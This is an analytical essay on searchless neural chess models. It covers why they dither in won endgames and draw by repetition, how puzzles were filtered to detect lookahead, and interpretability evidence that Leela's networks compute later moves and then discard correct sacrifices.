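Each doubling adds less than two pawns to the ceiling. The puzzle scores differ by less than their margin of error, which is unsurprising because most puzzles test whether a model can find a win, not how efficiently it finishes one. Two forced mates both have the value 100% before binning, so no number of bins can separate them, and neither can the smoothing that the researchers applied during training, which spreads each label over neighbouring bins.

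The network's outputs are rarely exactly equal, so the model still has a highest-valued move to play. When several moves belong in the top bin, this is the one the network is most confident about, which may not be the fastest win. If short mates are easier to recognise, the model may slightly favour them, though its training never rewarded choosing them.

Training on Stockfish's preferred moves instead of action values wouldn't avoid the problem. When several moves had the same value, the researchers picked one arbitrarily as the label. A policy trained on these labels would learn to imitate arbitrary choices between mates.

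### From tied moves to aimless play

A player who carries out a forced mate gets one move closer to it each turn, while one who chooses arbitrarily among winning moves may get closer, stay at the same distance or move further away. If, at each turn, half of the winning moves shorten the mate by one move and the other half lengthen it by one, a player choosing arbitrarily has a one-in-eight chance of completing a mate in three in three moves.

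A player who remembered its plan could stick to it, but a model doesn't need memory if its values rise as mate gets closer. It could choose afresh on every move and still make steady progress, since the fastest mate from the new position would usually continue the previous plan or improve on it. Indecision therefore requires both tied values and a lack of memory, so removing the ties would be enough to cure it.

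### Repetition and the missing history

Under the current rules, a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and the fifth occurrence ends the game automatically. Two positions count as the same if they have the same pieces on the same squares, the same player to move, and the same castling and en passant rights. The text that DeepMind's model receives includes these details for the current position but not for earlier ones.

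It does include the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, which the model would need for the fifty-move rule (a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move). This counter also gives a little information about repetition. Returning to a position takes at least four plies, so the third occurrence comes at least eight plies after the first, with no capture or pawn move in between. If the counter is below seven, the model's next move can't complete a threefold repetition. If it is seven or higher, a repetition is possible, but the counter doesn't show whether the players have been repeating moves or making new ones.

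Game theorist Seven (2026) proved in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* that a player who can force a win can do so without any position occurring twice. A winning player therefore doesn't need the game's history to avoid these draws, so the lack of history doesn't completely explain them.

The proof uses the same counter. For each winning position *P*, let *H*(*P*) be the highest value of the counter at which the player can still force a win. A lower counter never hurts, because it leaves more time before the fifty-move rule applies. The player always chooses the move that would win even if the counter stood at *H*(*P*). Unless that move is a capture or a pawn move, the next position *Q* must still be winning with the counter one higher, so

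*H*(*Q*) ≥ *H*(*P*) + 1.

The same is true of the opponent's replies. *H* therefore rises with every ply until the next capture or pawn move. Captures and pawn moves are irreversible, so no earlier position can recur after one. If neither is played, a position *P* still can't recur, because *H*(*P*) would have to be greater than itself.

This strategy depends only on the current position, so a model with the same input as DeepMind's could follow it if it ranked the moves correctly. A model that always played the fastest mate would also avoid repetition, because the distance to mate would keep falling. The two errors are therefore closely related in won positions. Tied values let the model return to an earlier position, and without the game history it cannot detect the repetition.

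The theorem shows that a suitable ranking exists, not that a network can easily learn it. Game history also remains useful in some situations. If a position has already occurred twice, a model may need the history to avoid passing through it again, which risks a draw even on the way to a win. A losing model would benefit from a repetition, but it can't reliably find one without a record of the game.

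### What the workarounds leave unsolved

Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for each error when their models played on Lichess. To deal with indecision, the program checks whether the network gives each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99% (an advantage of about 1,248 centipawns). If Stockfish confirms this, the program plays the move that Stockfish ranks highest among the five.

This makes the finish more consistent, but only because of Stockfish's search. A quick mate in one of these games is not evidence that the network can find quick mates. The rule also requires five overwhelming moves, but the model can switch between plans when it has only two. If only three or four moves win easily, the network still chooses its move without Stockfish.

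The program keeps a record of the game and checks whether each candidate move would complete a threefold repetition. If so, it sets the move's value to 50%, the value of a draw. The model then avoids the move when it rates the position as winning and favours it when it rates the position as losing.

The check covers only repetitions that the model's own move would complete. A losing opponent may be able to give check repeatedly, and the third occurrence of the position may come after one of the opponent's moves. To avoid that draw, the model has to choose a different line earlier. The researchers acknowledge that their models can't plan ahead to reduce this risk.

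### The same errors in programs that search

These errors also occur in SOLIS, a chess program that searches three to five plies, which suggests that they don't show an inability to look ahead, since search should remove errors of that kind. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, trained SOLIS's transformer on five million positions from DeepMind's dataset. The transformer converts each position into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for positions with similar winning chances. One direction through the resulting space runs from positions won for Black to positions won for White. The program scores a position by how far it lies in that direction, and its search normally follows only the three best-scoring moves at each turn. With a five-ply search, SOLIS reached a rating above 2500 in games against strength-limited versions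 of Stockfish.

Like DeepMind's model, SOLIS receives the current position as text, with no earlier positions, and every forced mate counts as a 100% chance of winning. Hamara and colleagues report both indecision in won positions and draws by repetition. In one game against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200, SOLIS used a five-ply search and reached a winning endgame, but allowed a draw by repetition.

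In another game, in which both programs searched three plies, SOLIS had many winning continuations for several moves in a row but still drew. The published moves show that it put a knight next to Black's king on move 53, and the king took it. Towards the end, SOLIS's rook moved up and down the c-file, and the same position arose four times. The researchers present this game as an example of indecision, but it also shows how indecision can lead to repetition.

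A three-ply search easily covers a capture on the next ply, so the short horizon probably doesn't explain the lost knight. More likely, the knight was lost because the position looked completely won with or without it. The short search may still have contributed to the draw, because a program that could search all the way to mate might have found a way to finish. The game shows only that a few plies of lookahead aren't enough to prevent these errors.

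The Leela project had a related problem when it first connected its search to endgame tablebases. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) explains that the program could look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but only immediately after a capture or pawn move, and it couldn't look up how far away the next such move was. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, Leela might give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, because it treated this as an improvement to 100%. It then had to win the new position without further help, and sometimes drew or lost. The project reports that such failures weren't rare, although the tablebases improved Leela's play on average.

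A user in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* describes similar behaviour in a later version of Leela, again with search. In won endgames, it gave away pieces for nothing and played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. This is one person's impression, but it matches what we would expect from a program that has no preference for winning sooner.

### What indecision can show about lookahead

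A program could search every line to the end of the game but score each one only as a win, a draw or a loss. It would give a mate in one and a mate in forty the same score, so it could delay winning as much as DeepMind's model does. If it took the fifty-move rule and earlier positions into account, it would still win eventually, because it would reject further delay once that would lead to a draw. If it ignored earlier positions, it could draw by repetition despite its perfect search.

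Indecision is poor evidence that a model doesn't look ahead, because the training target could also make a model that looks ahead indecisive. Efficient play isn't evidence of lookahead either, since Garrido Merchán's networks finished their endgames quickly by using stored distances to mate.

A move that turns a win into a draw is more informative than one that only delays the win. The imaginary program never plays a move that gives up a win under the rules it takes into account. A searchless model that does so has made an evaluation error, and researchers can ask how many plies of search would have been needed to detect it. Tests that count only changes in the result, like most of the endgame tests described earlier, already separate lost wins from delayed ones.

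If a mate puzzle also contains a slower mate, the exact-match scoring that Ruoss and colleagues used could mark the model wrong for playing it, even though the model's training treated the two mates as equally good.

### Changing the target and the input

Researchers could test these explanations by changing one part of the training or input at a time and having the model play out the same won positions after each change. They would need to record how often the model wins, how many moves it takes and how many games end in repetition.

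| Change | Expected result if the explanation is right | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Label mates by length | Faster mates and fewer repetitions | None on a trained searchless model |
| Break ties by predicted game length | Faster wins | None for searchless play |
| Add earlier positions to the input | Fewer draws by repetition | None that isolates the effect |

Distance labels would be the most direct test for DeepMind's model. Stockfish already reports the length of each mate it finds, so the researchers could keep this number instead of replacing it with a 100% win probability. They would also need separate bins for mates of different lengths, because a small deduction for a longer mate would still leave it in the top bin. Some labels would be wrong, since the mate Stockfish finds in 50 milliseconds may not be the shortest.

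If training with distance labels ended the indecision, we could conclude that the training target was the main cause. This wouldn't show that the network had started to calculate, because it could learn to estimate the length of a mate from familiar patterns. Persistent indecision would tell us more, because it would mean that the network couldn't rank mates by length even after training to do so. Garrido Merchán's networks don't show which would happen, because they didn't have to learn the distances.

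*Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) announces support for a network output that estimates how many moves are left in the game. The developers hoped that Leela's search would use this estimate to find shorter wins and spend less time "shuffling" pieces back and forth. They also hoped that training on games played this way would teach the network to avoid shuffling even when the search didn't use the estimate. The second effect is more relevant to searchless play, but the announcement gives no measurements because the project was only starting to train networks with this output.

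A simple experiment could use the output without a tree search. The program would evaluate the position after each legal move, keep the moves with a predicted winning chance above 99%, and play the one with the fewest predicted plies left. Comparing this with the ordinary state-value rule would show how much the tie-break helps. However, the output predicts the length of games like those in training, not the distance to mate with best play. If Leela made slow progress in a certain kind of endgame during training, the network would learn to predict long games from such endgames.

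Miłosz and colleagues say that BT4 already converts decided positions well, but they don't report how many moves it needs or how often it repeats a position. Their self-play training is unlikely to have made it faster, because its target has the same ceiling as DeepMind's. The training judges a move by its *advantage*,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *v*(*s′*)) − *v*(*s*),

where *v*(*s*) is the expected score of the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *s′* is the position after the move. In a completely won position, *v*(*s*) is 1, and after any winning move the opponent's score *v*(*s′*) is 0. The advantage of every winning move is therefore zero, whether it leads to mate in one or mate in twenty.

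The researchers made self-play more decisive in such positions. The more certain the network is of the result, the more strongly the program favours its top move when sampling. This helps prevent accidental blunders and shortens the training games, but the network's top move may still not be the fastest win.

Adding earlier positions to the input would address repetition more directly. Leela's networks already receive the previous seven positions, and Monroe and Chalmers describe an input that also marks whether each position is a repetition. Their largest network reached a rating of 2347 using its policy, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's largest model. We can't attribute the improvement to history, because the two networks also differ in architecture and training data, and Monroe and Chalmers didn't train a version without history.

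A better comparison may already be possible between Leela's T82 network and the version that Jenner and colleagues retrained without history. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the two generally behave alike, with minor differences in individual positions. Nobody appears to have compared how often they draw won games by repetition. Playing both versions from the same winning endgames would nearly isolate the effect of history, although the retrained network may have kept some behaviour that the original learned with history.

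History could also reduce indecision, because the last few positions show which moves the network has just played and perhaps which plan it was following. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train four versions of a network, one with history only, one with distance labels only, one with both and one with neither.

### Why the model rates higher against humans than against bots

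Failure to finish won games is one possible reason for the gap between the two Lichess ratings of DeepMind's largest transformer. The model earned 2895 in 174 blitz games against humans, and 2299 in 228 games of which fewer than 4.5% were against humans and the rest against bots. It was also rated 2299 in the researchers' own tournament, but they set the tournament scale to match its Lichess rating against bots, so this doesn't independently confirm the lower figure.

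One of the three explanations Ruoss and colleagues suggest for the gap between the model's ratings against humans and bots is that humans tend to resign when the model has an overwhelming advantage, whereas bots play on and give it a chance to go wrong. This probably contributes to the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against opponents rated 2299, while a player rated 2299 would score 50%. To lower the score that far, indecision would have to turn nearly all the model's wins into draws, or about half of them into losses. The Stockfish workaround should also have prevented many of these failures.

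Another explanation is that the ratings aren't on the same scale. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the two groups, and a rating of 2300 may represent different strengths in each. Miłosz and colleagues add that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of the same strength, so 2895 isn't comparable with a grandmaster's official rating. A useful check would be to have a search-based program play only humans too. If its rating also rose by several hundred points, the difference between the groups would probably account for most of the gap. The researchers didn't do this for any other program in their comparison.

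The remaining explanation is that bots punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than humans do. To assess its style, the researchers recruited players of at least National Master level, who found that it attacks aggressively, often sacrifices material and tends to set its opponents difficult problems, even when its moves aren't objectively best. In one game against a human, it sacrificed a piece to expose the king. Stockfish rated the sacrifice unsound, but the opponent failed to keep the advantage and blundered six moves later.

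In most of the model's losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one example, material was level when the model, playing Black, captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White advanced a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for White's queen to attack it. White took the bishop on the next move, four plies after the position in which the model chose the capture.

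This mistake is better evidence about calculation than indecision is. The game was still undecided, so the ceiling on winning positions can't explain it, and the refutation didn't depend on earlier positions. A four-ply search that counted material would have found the loss of the bishop.

In another game, the model captured a knight on b4 with its rook and evaluated the position as better for Black, while Stockfish evaluated it as better for White. By the model's next turn, two plies later, its evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. It evaluated the position correctly once the opponent's reply was on the board, but it hadn't taken that reply into account when choosing the capture. The masters selected these games as illustrations and didn't count the blunders or sort them by the depth needed to avoid them, so the games don't show how often the model misses a refutation this short.

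## Puzzles selected to require lookahead, and correct moves the network finds but does not play

A network can solve a puzzle without looking ahead if it would have played the winning move anyway. Jenner and colleagues tried to exclude such puzzles by discarding those in which a much weaker network also found the move. This makes a correct answer better evidence of lookahead. Wrong answers remain hard to interpret, because later work on the same network found thousands of puzzles in which it ranks the right move first partway through its computation but plays a different one.

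### Filtering with a weak network

The weak network, Little Demon 2, is convolutional and has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than T82, the Leela network under study. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met four conditions:

- The principal variation has at least three plies.
- The weak network gives the right first move a probability below 5%.
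- The weak network gives the opponent's reply more than 70%, so the line is close to forced.
- Leela gives the right move at least 50% at each of the player's turns.

Cruz and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* report these thresholds. The original paper instead gives a maximum of 10% for every move by the player and a minimum of 50% for the reply. Jenner and colleagues chose their cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles, and didn't adjust them to improve their later results. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

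They filtered puzzles with the weak network rather than selecting those with high human ratings because the network measures what is hard for a neural network, whereas a human rating also reflects the oversights people are prone to. The filter also works where no human ratings exist.

The filter makes lucky guesses less likely, but Leela's advantage over the weak network, Little Demon 2, could still come from having learned more patterns instead of from lookahead. Little Demon 2 may also miss some short tactics only because the pieces are far apart, a known weakness of Leela's convolutional networks.

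In 83% of the puzzles that pass the filter, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering, mostly because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The internal signs of lookahead are weaker in the other 17%. The results therefore apply to sharp, forcing positions that Leela solves, and provide little evidence of how often it looks ahead in an ordinary game. The set also can't be used to measure accuracy, because it was built to include only puzzles that Leela gets right.

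### Pairs of nearly identical positions

Jenner and colleagues also used the weak network to build pairs of positions. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered boards, each with one change: an added pawn, a removed pawn, or a piece other than a pawn moved to an empty square. It kept an altered board only if

- Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10%,
- the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, and
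- Leela didn't rate the new position as clearly better for the player.

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A fall of 0.2 lowers a probability of 5% to about 4.1%, so the weak network's output hardly changes. The program chose the passing board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least overall.

The second condition excludes obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square the player wants to move to. The third excludes changes that spoil the solution only by giving the player a better move, such as capturing an undefended queen. In the puzzle described earlier, where White gives up a knight on g6 and mates with a rook on h4, the altered square is h6, on the same file as the rook's destination. The change affects the third ply, while the first looks much the same.

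These pairs let researchers trace where in the network the response to small details comes from. Unlike the altered puzzles in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, they can't be used to measure how reliably the network responds to those details, because the program kept only boards on which Leela's answer had changed.

### Checking the inference inside the network

In their first internal test, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original board but replaced its activations (intermediate values) for one square with those from the altered board. At layer 10, doing this for the square where the third ply lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the destinations of the first and third plies averaged 0.55.

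The second test blocked the flow of information between squares, which a transformer's attention heads carry. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third ply's destination square back to the first ply's. Setting that single link to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. In lines longer than three plies, the test stopped the heads that match the piece moved on the third ply from passing on what it would do from its new square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

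The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input, to predict the player's best next move after the opponent's reply. Its accuracy was 92%, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These findings support the inference from the filtered puzzles. Leela's choice of a first move that the weak network misses often depends on information about a particular later move, which is lookahead as defined here. The findings don't show that this happens in every selected puzzle, and the single link has a large effect in only a minority of them. Jenner and colleagues don't describe the procedure that produces the information.

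### How far ahead the information reaches

Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies of the principal variation, which are the player's third and fourth moves. The longest lines needed a looser filter to leave enough puzzles. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and there was no condition on the reply. This left about 2,200 puzzles with seven-ply solutions.

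The probes became less accurate with each further move by the player. For the seventh ply, they were only slightly more accurate than on a random network, and copying activations for that move's square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that seven plies is near the limit of what this network looks ahead to. The limit is gradual and depends on the kind of puzzle. A later move had the most influence when the opponent captured on the square the player had moved to and the player then moved elsewhere, and the least when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. Some attention heads also responded more strongly in lines that ended in mate, and others in lines that didn't.

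Because scores depend on the type of puzzle, two sets of puzzles of equal length could give quite different scores if one contained more sacrifices. A researcher who compared only the puzzles' lengths might mistake this difference for a limit on depth.

Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares lines. In about 600 puzzles, Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Disrupting the third-ply square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, which would be expected if each first move depended partly on its own continuation. The effects were modest, and some groups of puzzles were small (the smallest had 36). This is some evidence of search in a narrow sense, but Cruz acknowledges that the results can't establish whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

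One of Cruz's side experiments used handmade positions with two different mates in two. In one simple example, Leela played neither, but the layer-12 head still attended mostly, though weakly, to the squares involved in the two mates. When a change to the position made the competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mating moves and the head attended to those squares much more strongly.

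### Moves that lead and then lose their lead

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies such failures on a large scale. To see which move the network favours at an intermediate layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained to the policy output. This gives a complete set of move probabilities after each of the 15 layers. The policies from the early and middle layers play weakly. The policy from the next-to-last layer was rated 1670 in the researchers' tournament, compared with 2268 for the whole network.

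They then looked for "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They used the same weak-network filter and left out mates in one. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela could finish every line if given the first move. They found 8,648 such puzzles. Among puzzles that Leela solves, 23,601 passed the same filter.

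In the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, so a three-ply search would have solved roughly 2,000 of the positions. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, counting any line in which the player's material drops below its starting level. Most of the correct first moves are checks, captures or both, but in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead.

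However, ranking first at some layer is weak evidence that the network has found a move. In one of the published examples, Black wins by capturing on b1 with the queen. The capture has a probability of 62.9% after the first layer, when the network tends to favour captures in general. It drops below 20% a few layers later, climbs to 57.0% after the next-to-last layer, and ends at 36.0%, just behind a quiet pawn move with 36.1%. The early lead probably reflects a crude preference for captures. Late leads are more interesting, and they are common. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the attention step of the final layer, with only one processing step left.

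### Whether lookahead produced the lead

The researchers repeated the three internal tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They counted lookahead as present if disrupting the third-ply square lowered the log odds of the right move further than 95% of disruptions to random squares did. By this measure, lookahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test.

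The network could hold information about a later move without that information causing it to rank the correct move first. The researchers tested this in 2,068 puzzles where lookahead was present and the correct move ranked first after the next-to-last layer. They cut the link that carries the information back to the first move's square, then checked whether the correct move still ranked first after that layer.

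| What the researchers cut | Right move lost its lead |
|---|---|
| Lookahead link in the layer-12 head | 29.9% |
| Strongest other link in that head | 5.8% |
| All 4,095 other links in that head | 9.8% |
| Lookahead links in two heads | 44.4% |
| Strongest other link in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

In a substantial share of these puzzles, the right move led because of information about the third ply. The true share could be higher, since the information may also travel by other routes. For the rest, the experiment doesn't establish whether the move led because of lookahead, a pattern or chance. The claim that Leela had worked out the solution is well supported for many forgotten puzzles, but not for all 8,648.

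The network's value output suggests a further qualification to the idea that it "finds" these moves.

| Average prediction | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Chance of winning, after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

Before the move, the value output gives the player a higher chance of losing (36.3%) than of winning. It identifies most of the wins only after the right move has been played. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after Leela's move, so a program that compared the two would usually choose correctly. But that comparison uses a ply of lookahead from outside the network.

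The value output directly estimates a 21.6% chance of winning. This is low, but the output learned to predict the results of games, so it should reflect how likely the player is to continue correctly. When the researchers averaged its predictions after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, they got a similar figure, 23.0%. More than half of that came from the right move, to which the policy gave an average probability of 16.9%. The network can therefore give a low evaluation even when it has partly identified the winning move, which weakens one of the arguments in the dispute over composed problems.

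### A late preference for safe moves

The replacement of sacrifices by quiet moves suggested that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, the researchers borrowed terms from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, which scores features such as king safety and threats separately. For each layer and each feature *c*, they calculated

Σ *p*(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before)],

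where *p*(*m*) is the probability the layer gives to move *m* and the sum covers all legal moves. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, the result is 11 centipawns. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers leaned towards creating threats and exposing the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

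To test whether the shift caused the lost solutions, the researchers tried to reverse it. They calculated which direction of change in the activations would make the final policy less sensitive to the opponent's threats, then moved the activations in that direction after the next-to-last layer. They chose the size of the change using the general set of 10,000 puzzles. It recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that were in both sets.

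On the general set, whole-line accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the strength of the push on half of the puzzles and measured accuracy on the other half, so the gain doesn't come from fitting the setting to the test. With one fixed setting on the full set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random pushes helped much less. When the researchers used the data to select from all the Stockfish terms, the selected term was safety-related in all 200 random splits.

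This is good evidence that a preference for safety keeps many right moves out of first place, but weaker evidence that those moves came from lookahead. The push towards aggression solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Together with the totals, these percentages imply that the network originally failed about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 others, so nearly half of the 519 gains came from puzzles that no layer had solved. The push probably helps with these because puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks. As with the puzzle-trained version of BT4, a higher puzzle score doesn't mean that the adjusted network plays better chess.

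The Stockfish terms are also only approximate measures of safety. They score the position one ply after each move, and the network may represent safety differently. The researchers checked whether the terms were just proxies for types of move such as checks and captures. Terms more closely related to move types tended to work better, but three of the four safety terms worked better than that relationship predicted. How the network implements the preference remains unknown. The researchers also saw correct moves become the top choice and then lose that position in four other Leela networks, but they ran the causal tests only on T82.

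### What the training target asked for

Alternatively, Leela may have learned to avoid these moves during training. Its policy learned to imitate searches, and if those searches neglected strange sacrifices, an accurate imitation would neglect them too.

The researchers ran the self-play search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Had these positions occurred in training, the target would have put almost all its weight on the solution. In 77.5% of cases, the policy after the next-to-last layer was closer to this target than the final policy was, by the measure of error used in training.

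The last layer thus makes the network worse on these positions, although it makes the network much stronger overall. This is probably because quiet, safe moves are usually right in the games Leela learned from, so it learned to prefer them even in the rare positions where they are wrong. Leela recovers the solutions with enough search, but a searchless model plays the wrong move because it has nothing to correct this preference.

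### What a missed mate can show

If a searchless model misses a mate in two, its move was not decided by a reliable three-ply search. The model may still have looked ahead, as Leela probably did in at least some of the forgotten mates. A test that scores only the final move would give such a failure the same score as one in which the network never considered the sacrifice.

Accuracy on deep puzzles can therefore underestimate how often lookahead occurs, while lucky guesses lead to overestimates. Filtering puzzles with a weak network reduces the overestimates but not the underestimates. It may even make underestimates more common, because it selects a disproportionate number of sacrifices, which the late layers tend to reject. Such rejections could also partly explain why BT4's accuracy gradually falls on longer mates, if those mates require more sacrifices or give the right move a smaller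 lead over the alternatives. Self-play training mainly corrected mistakes in which BT4 had nearly chosen the right move, but nobody has measured in how many of them an earlier layer had favoured that move.

On the general puzzle set, an estimated 700 failed puzzles were not solved at any layer, compared with 450 where an intermediate layer found the correct move but the network did not play it. Readings from intermediate layers can miss information that the network holds in another form, but there is no reason to credit the network with solving those 700.

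The altered boards offer a way to look for partial lookahead without examining the network's internals. If the model gives the winning sacrifice 17% but plays something else, a researcher could change the board so that the follow-up no longer works but the sacrifice looks just as natural, and see whether the 17% falls. For 86.3% of the forgotten puzzles, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found a one-piece change that lowered Leela's log odds for the right move by at least 1.0, enough to reduce 17% to about 7%, while the weak network's output hardly changed. The researchers searched through many changes to find each one, so this figure isn't a fair test by itself. A fair test would choose the change in advance, using only the solution, and compare its effect with that of equally small changes that leave the follow-up intact.

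## How a good static evaluation can pass for calculation

A searchless model can play every move of a long combination correctly without calculating any of it, if it estimates the quality of each move accurately enough. A network can learn to make such estimates from the results of other programs' searches. To judge what success on a deep puzzle proves, we need to know how accurate the estimates must be and how a network could produce them.

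### Exact values make calculation unnecessary

Suppose a player knew the true value of every position: 1 if the player to move can force a win, ½ if best play leads to a draw, and 0 if the opponent can force a win. Let *V*(*s*) be the value of position *s*, and *s*ₐ the position after move *a*. It is then the opponent's turn, so the move is worth 1 − *V*(*s*ₐ) to the player who makes it, and

*V*(*s*) = the maximum over all legal moves *a* of 1 − *V*(*s*ₐ).

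At least one move reaches this maximum, and the player can find it by comparing the positions one ply ahead. By the same equation, no reply gives the opponent more than *V*(*s*ₐ), so the player's value after any reply is at least *V*(*s*). A player who repeats this procedure never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. With exact action values, the player wouldn't need to generate the next positions.

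The longest king-and-rook mates by Garrido Merchán's endgame networks take 16 moves, or 31 plies. Someone who saw only the moves might think the networks had searched 31 plies ahead, although they only look up stored distances to mate.

Nobody can store such values for every chess position. Claude Shannon estimated that there are around 10⁴³ possible positions, while DeepMind's training set contains about 530 million. A network that plays full games therefore has to estimate the values of positions that were not in its training data.

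### Search done in advance

Ruoss and colleagues call their approach amortised planning, meaning that Stockfish's search is done once, before training, and its results are used in many later games. Stockfish produced 15.3 billion labels at 50 milliseconds each, which would have taken about 8,864 days, or 24 years, without parallel processing. Training then compressed these results into a network with 270 million parameters. With about 57 labels per parameter, the network can't have stored every label separately. During a game, it estimates the result of Stockfish's search without repeating any of it.

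Leela's networks learn from a different search. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network, CF-240M, on self-play games in which an older network searched 600 nodes per move. They used about 15 billion positions from these games, so the policy labels summarised roughly nine trillion nodes of search. Miłosz and colleagues describe a policy trained this way as a distilled approximation of the search rather than the search itself.

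The quality of the search seems to matter more than the network that guides it. Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformers on self-play games generated by convolutional networks and by other Chessformers, and the resulting models were almost equally strong.

Leela's value output can reflect events even further ahead, because its training label is the final result of the game. A position may be labelled a draw because of something that happened a hundred moves later, far beyond the depth of the search that chose the next move.

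Amortisation explains where the information comes from but not how the network retrieves it. The network might repeat part of the search across its layers, or it might have learned which features of a position tend to go with which search results.

### How accurate the estimates must be

Let *Q*(*a*) be the true value of move *a* and *Q̂*(*a*) the model's estimate. Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the true value, and that the best move *a*\* is better than every other move *b* by more than 2ε. Then

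*Q̂*(*a*\*) ≥ *Q*(*a*\*) − ε > *Q*(*b*) + ε ≥ *Q̂*(*b*).

The best move therefore has the highest estimate, and the model plays it.

In a puzzle where the winning move is worth 95% and the next best 45%, the margin is 50 percentage points. The model will choose correctly if all its errors are below 25 points. For example, it could rate the winning move at 71% and the next best at 69% and still solve the puzzle.

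If two moves both have a 100% chance of winning, there is no margin between them, and the smallest evaluation error decides which one the model plays. The same evaluator can therefore solve hard puzzles and still fail to make progress in easy wins, where many moves share the maximum value.

The condition describes the worst case, in which the model underrates the best move by the full ε and overrates another move by the full ε. Errors that affect all moves equally cancel out, so a model that overrates every move in a position by 30 points will still rank them correctly.

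The condition doesn't include required depth or difficulty for humans. A win that takes 30 plies to prove is no harder for the model than one that takes three, unless the longer win causes larger errors in the model's estimates.

Puzzles tend to have wide margins by design. Lichess's *Puzzle Themes* sorts puzzles by the size of the advantage the solution wins, and in about 70% of puzzles the solution forces mate or wins an advantage of at least 600 centipawns. The table converts these advantages into winning chances with DeepMind's formula and assumes that the best alternative leaves an even position.

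| Type of puzzle | Number | Value of the right move | Margin (points) | Error that is always safe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage (200–600 centipawns) | 1,893,220 | 68–90% | 18–40 | Below 9–20 |
| Crushing (600 or more) | 2,440,238 | 90% or more | 40–50 | Below 20–25 |
| Checkmate | 1,974,121 | 100% | 50 | Below 25 |

The margins are narrower if the alternative also favours the player, and wider if it loses.

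In ordinary positions, several moves are often about equally good, so small evaluation errors often change which move the model prefers but usually make its position only slightly worse. This helps explain why the 16-layer network in Ruoss and colleagues' comparison of network depths solved 81.3% of puzzles from start to finish but chose Stockfish's preferred move in only 61.6% of ordinary positions.

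However, some puzzles are hard to evaluate despite wide margins. Suppose a player can give up a queen to force mate. An evaluator that only counts material scores the player as 900 centipawns behind, which the formula converts to a winning chance of about 3.5%. The true value is 100%, so the error is more than 96 points. The estimate would have to rise by more than 40 points for the sacrifice to rank above a quiet move rated at 45%. For that to happen, the network has to detect that the attack is worth more than the queen. It could do this by searching as far as the mate, but also by using a learned pattern.

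### Patterns that span several moves

A multi-move pattern represents a whole tactic as one arrangement of pieces. In a skewer, for example, a bishop checks the king, the king has to move, and the bishop captures a rook that was behind it. A player can find this by calculating the three plies, or by noticing in the current position that the king and rook are on the same diagonal and that the bishop can reach it.

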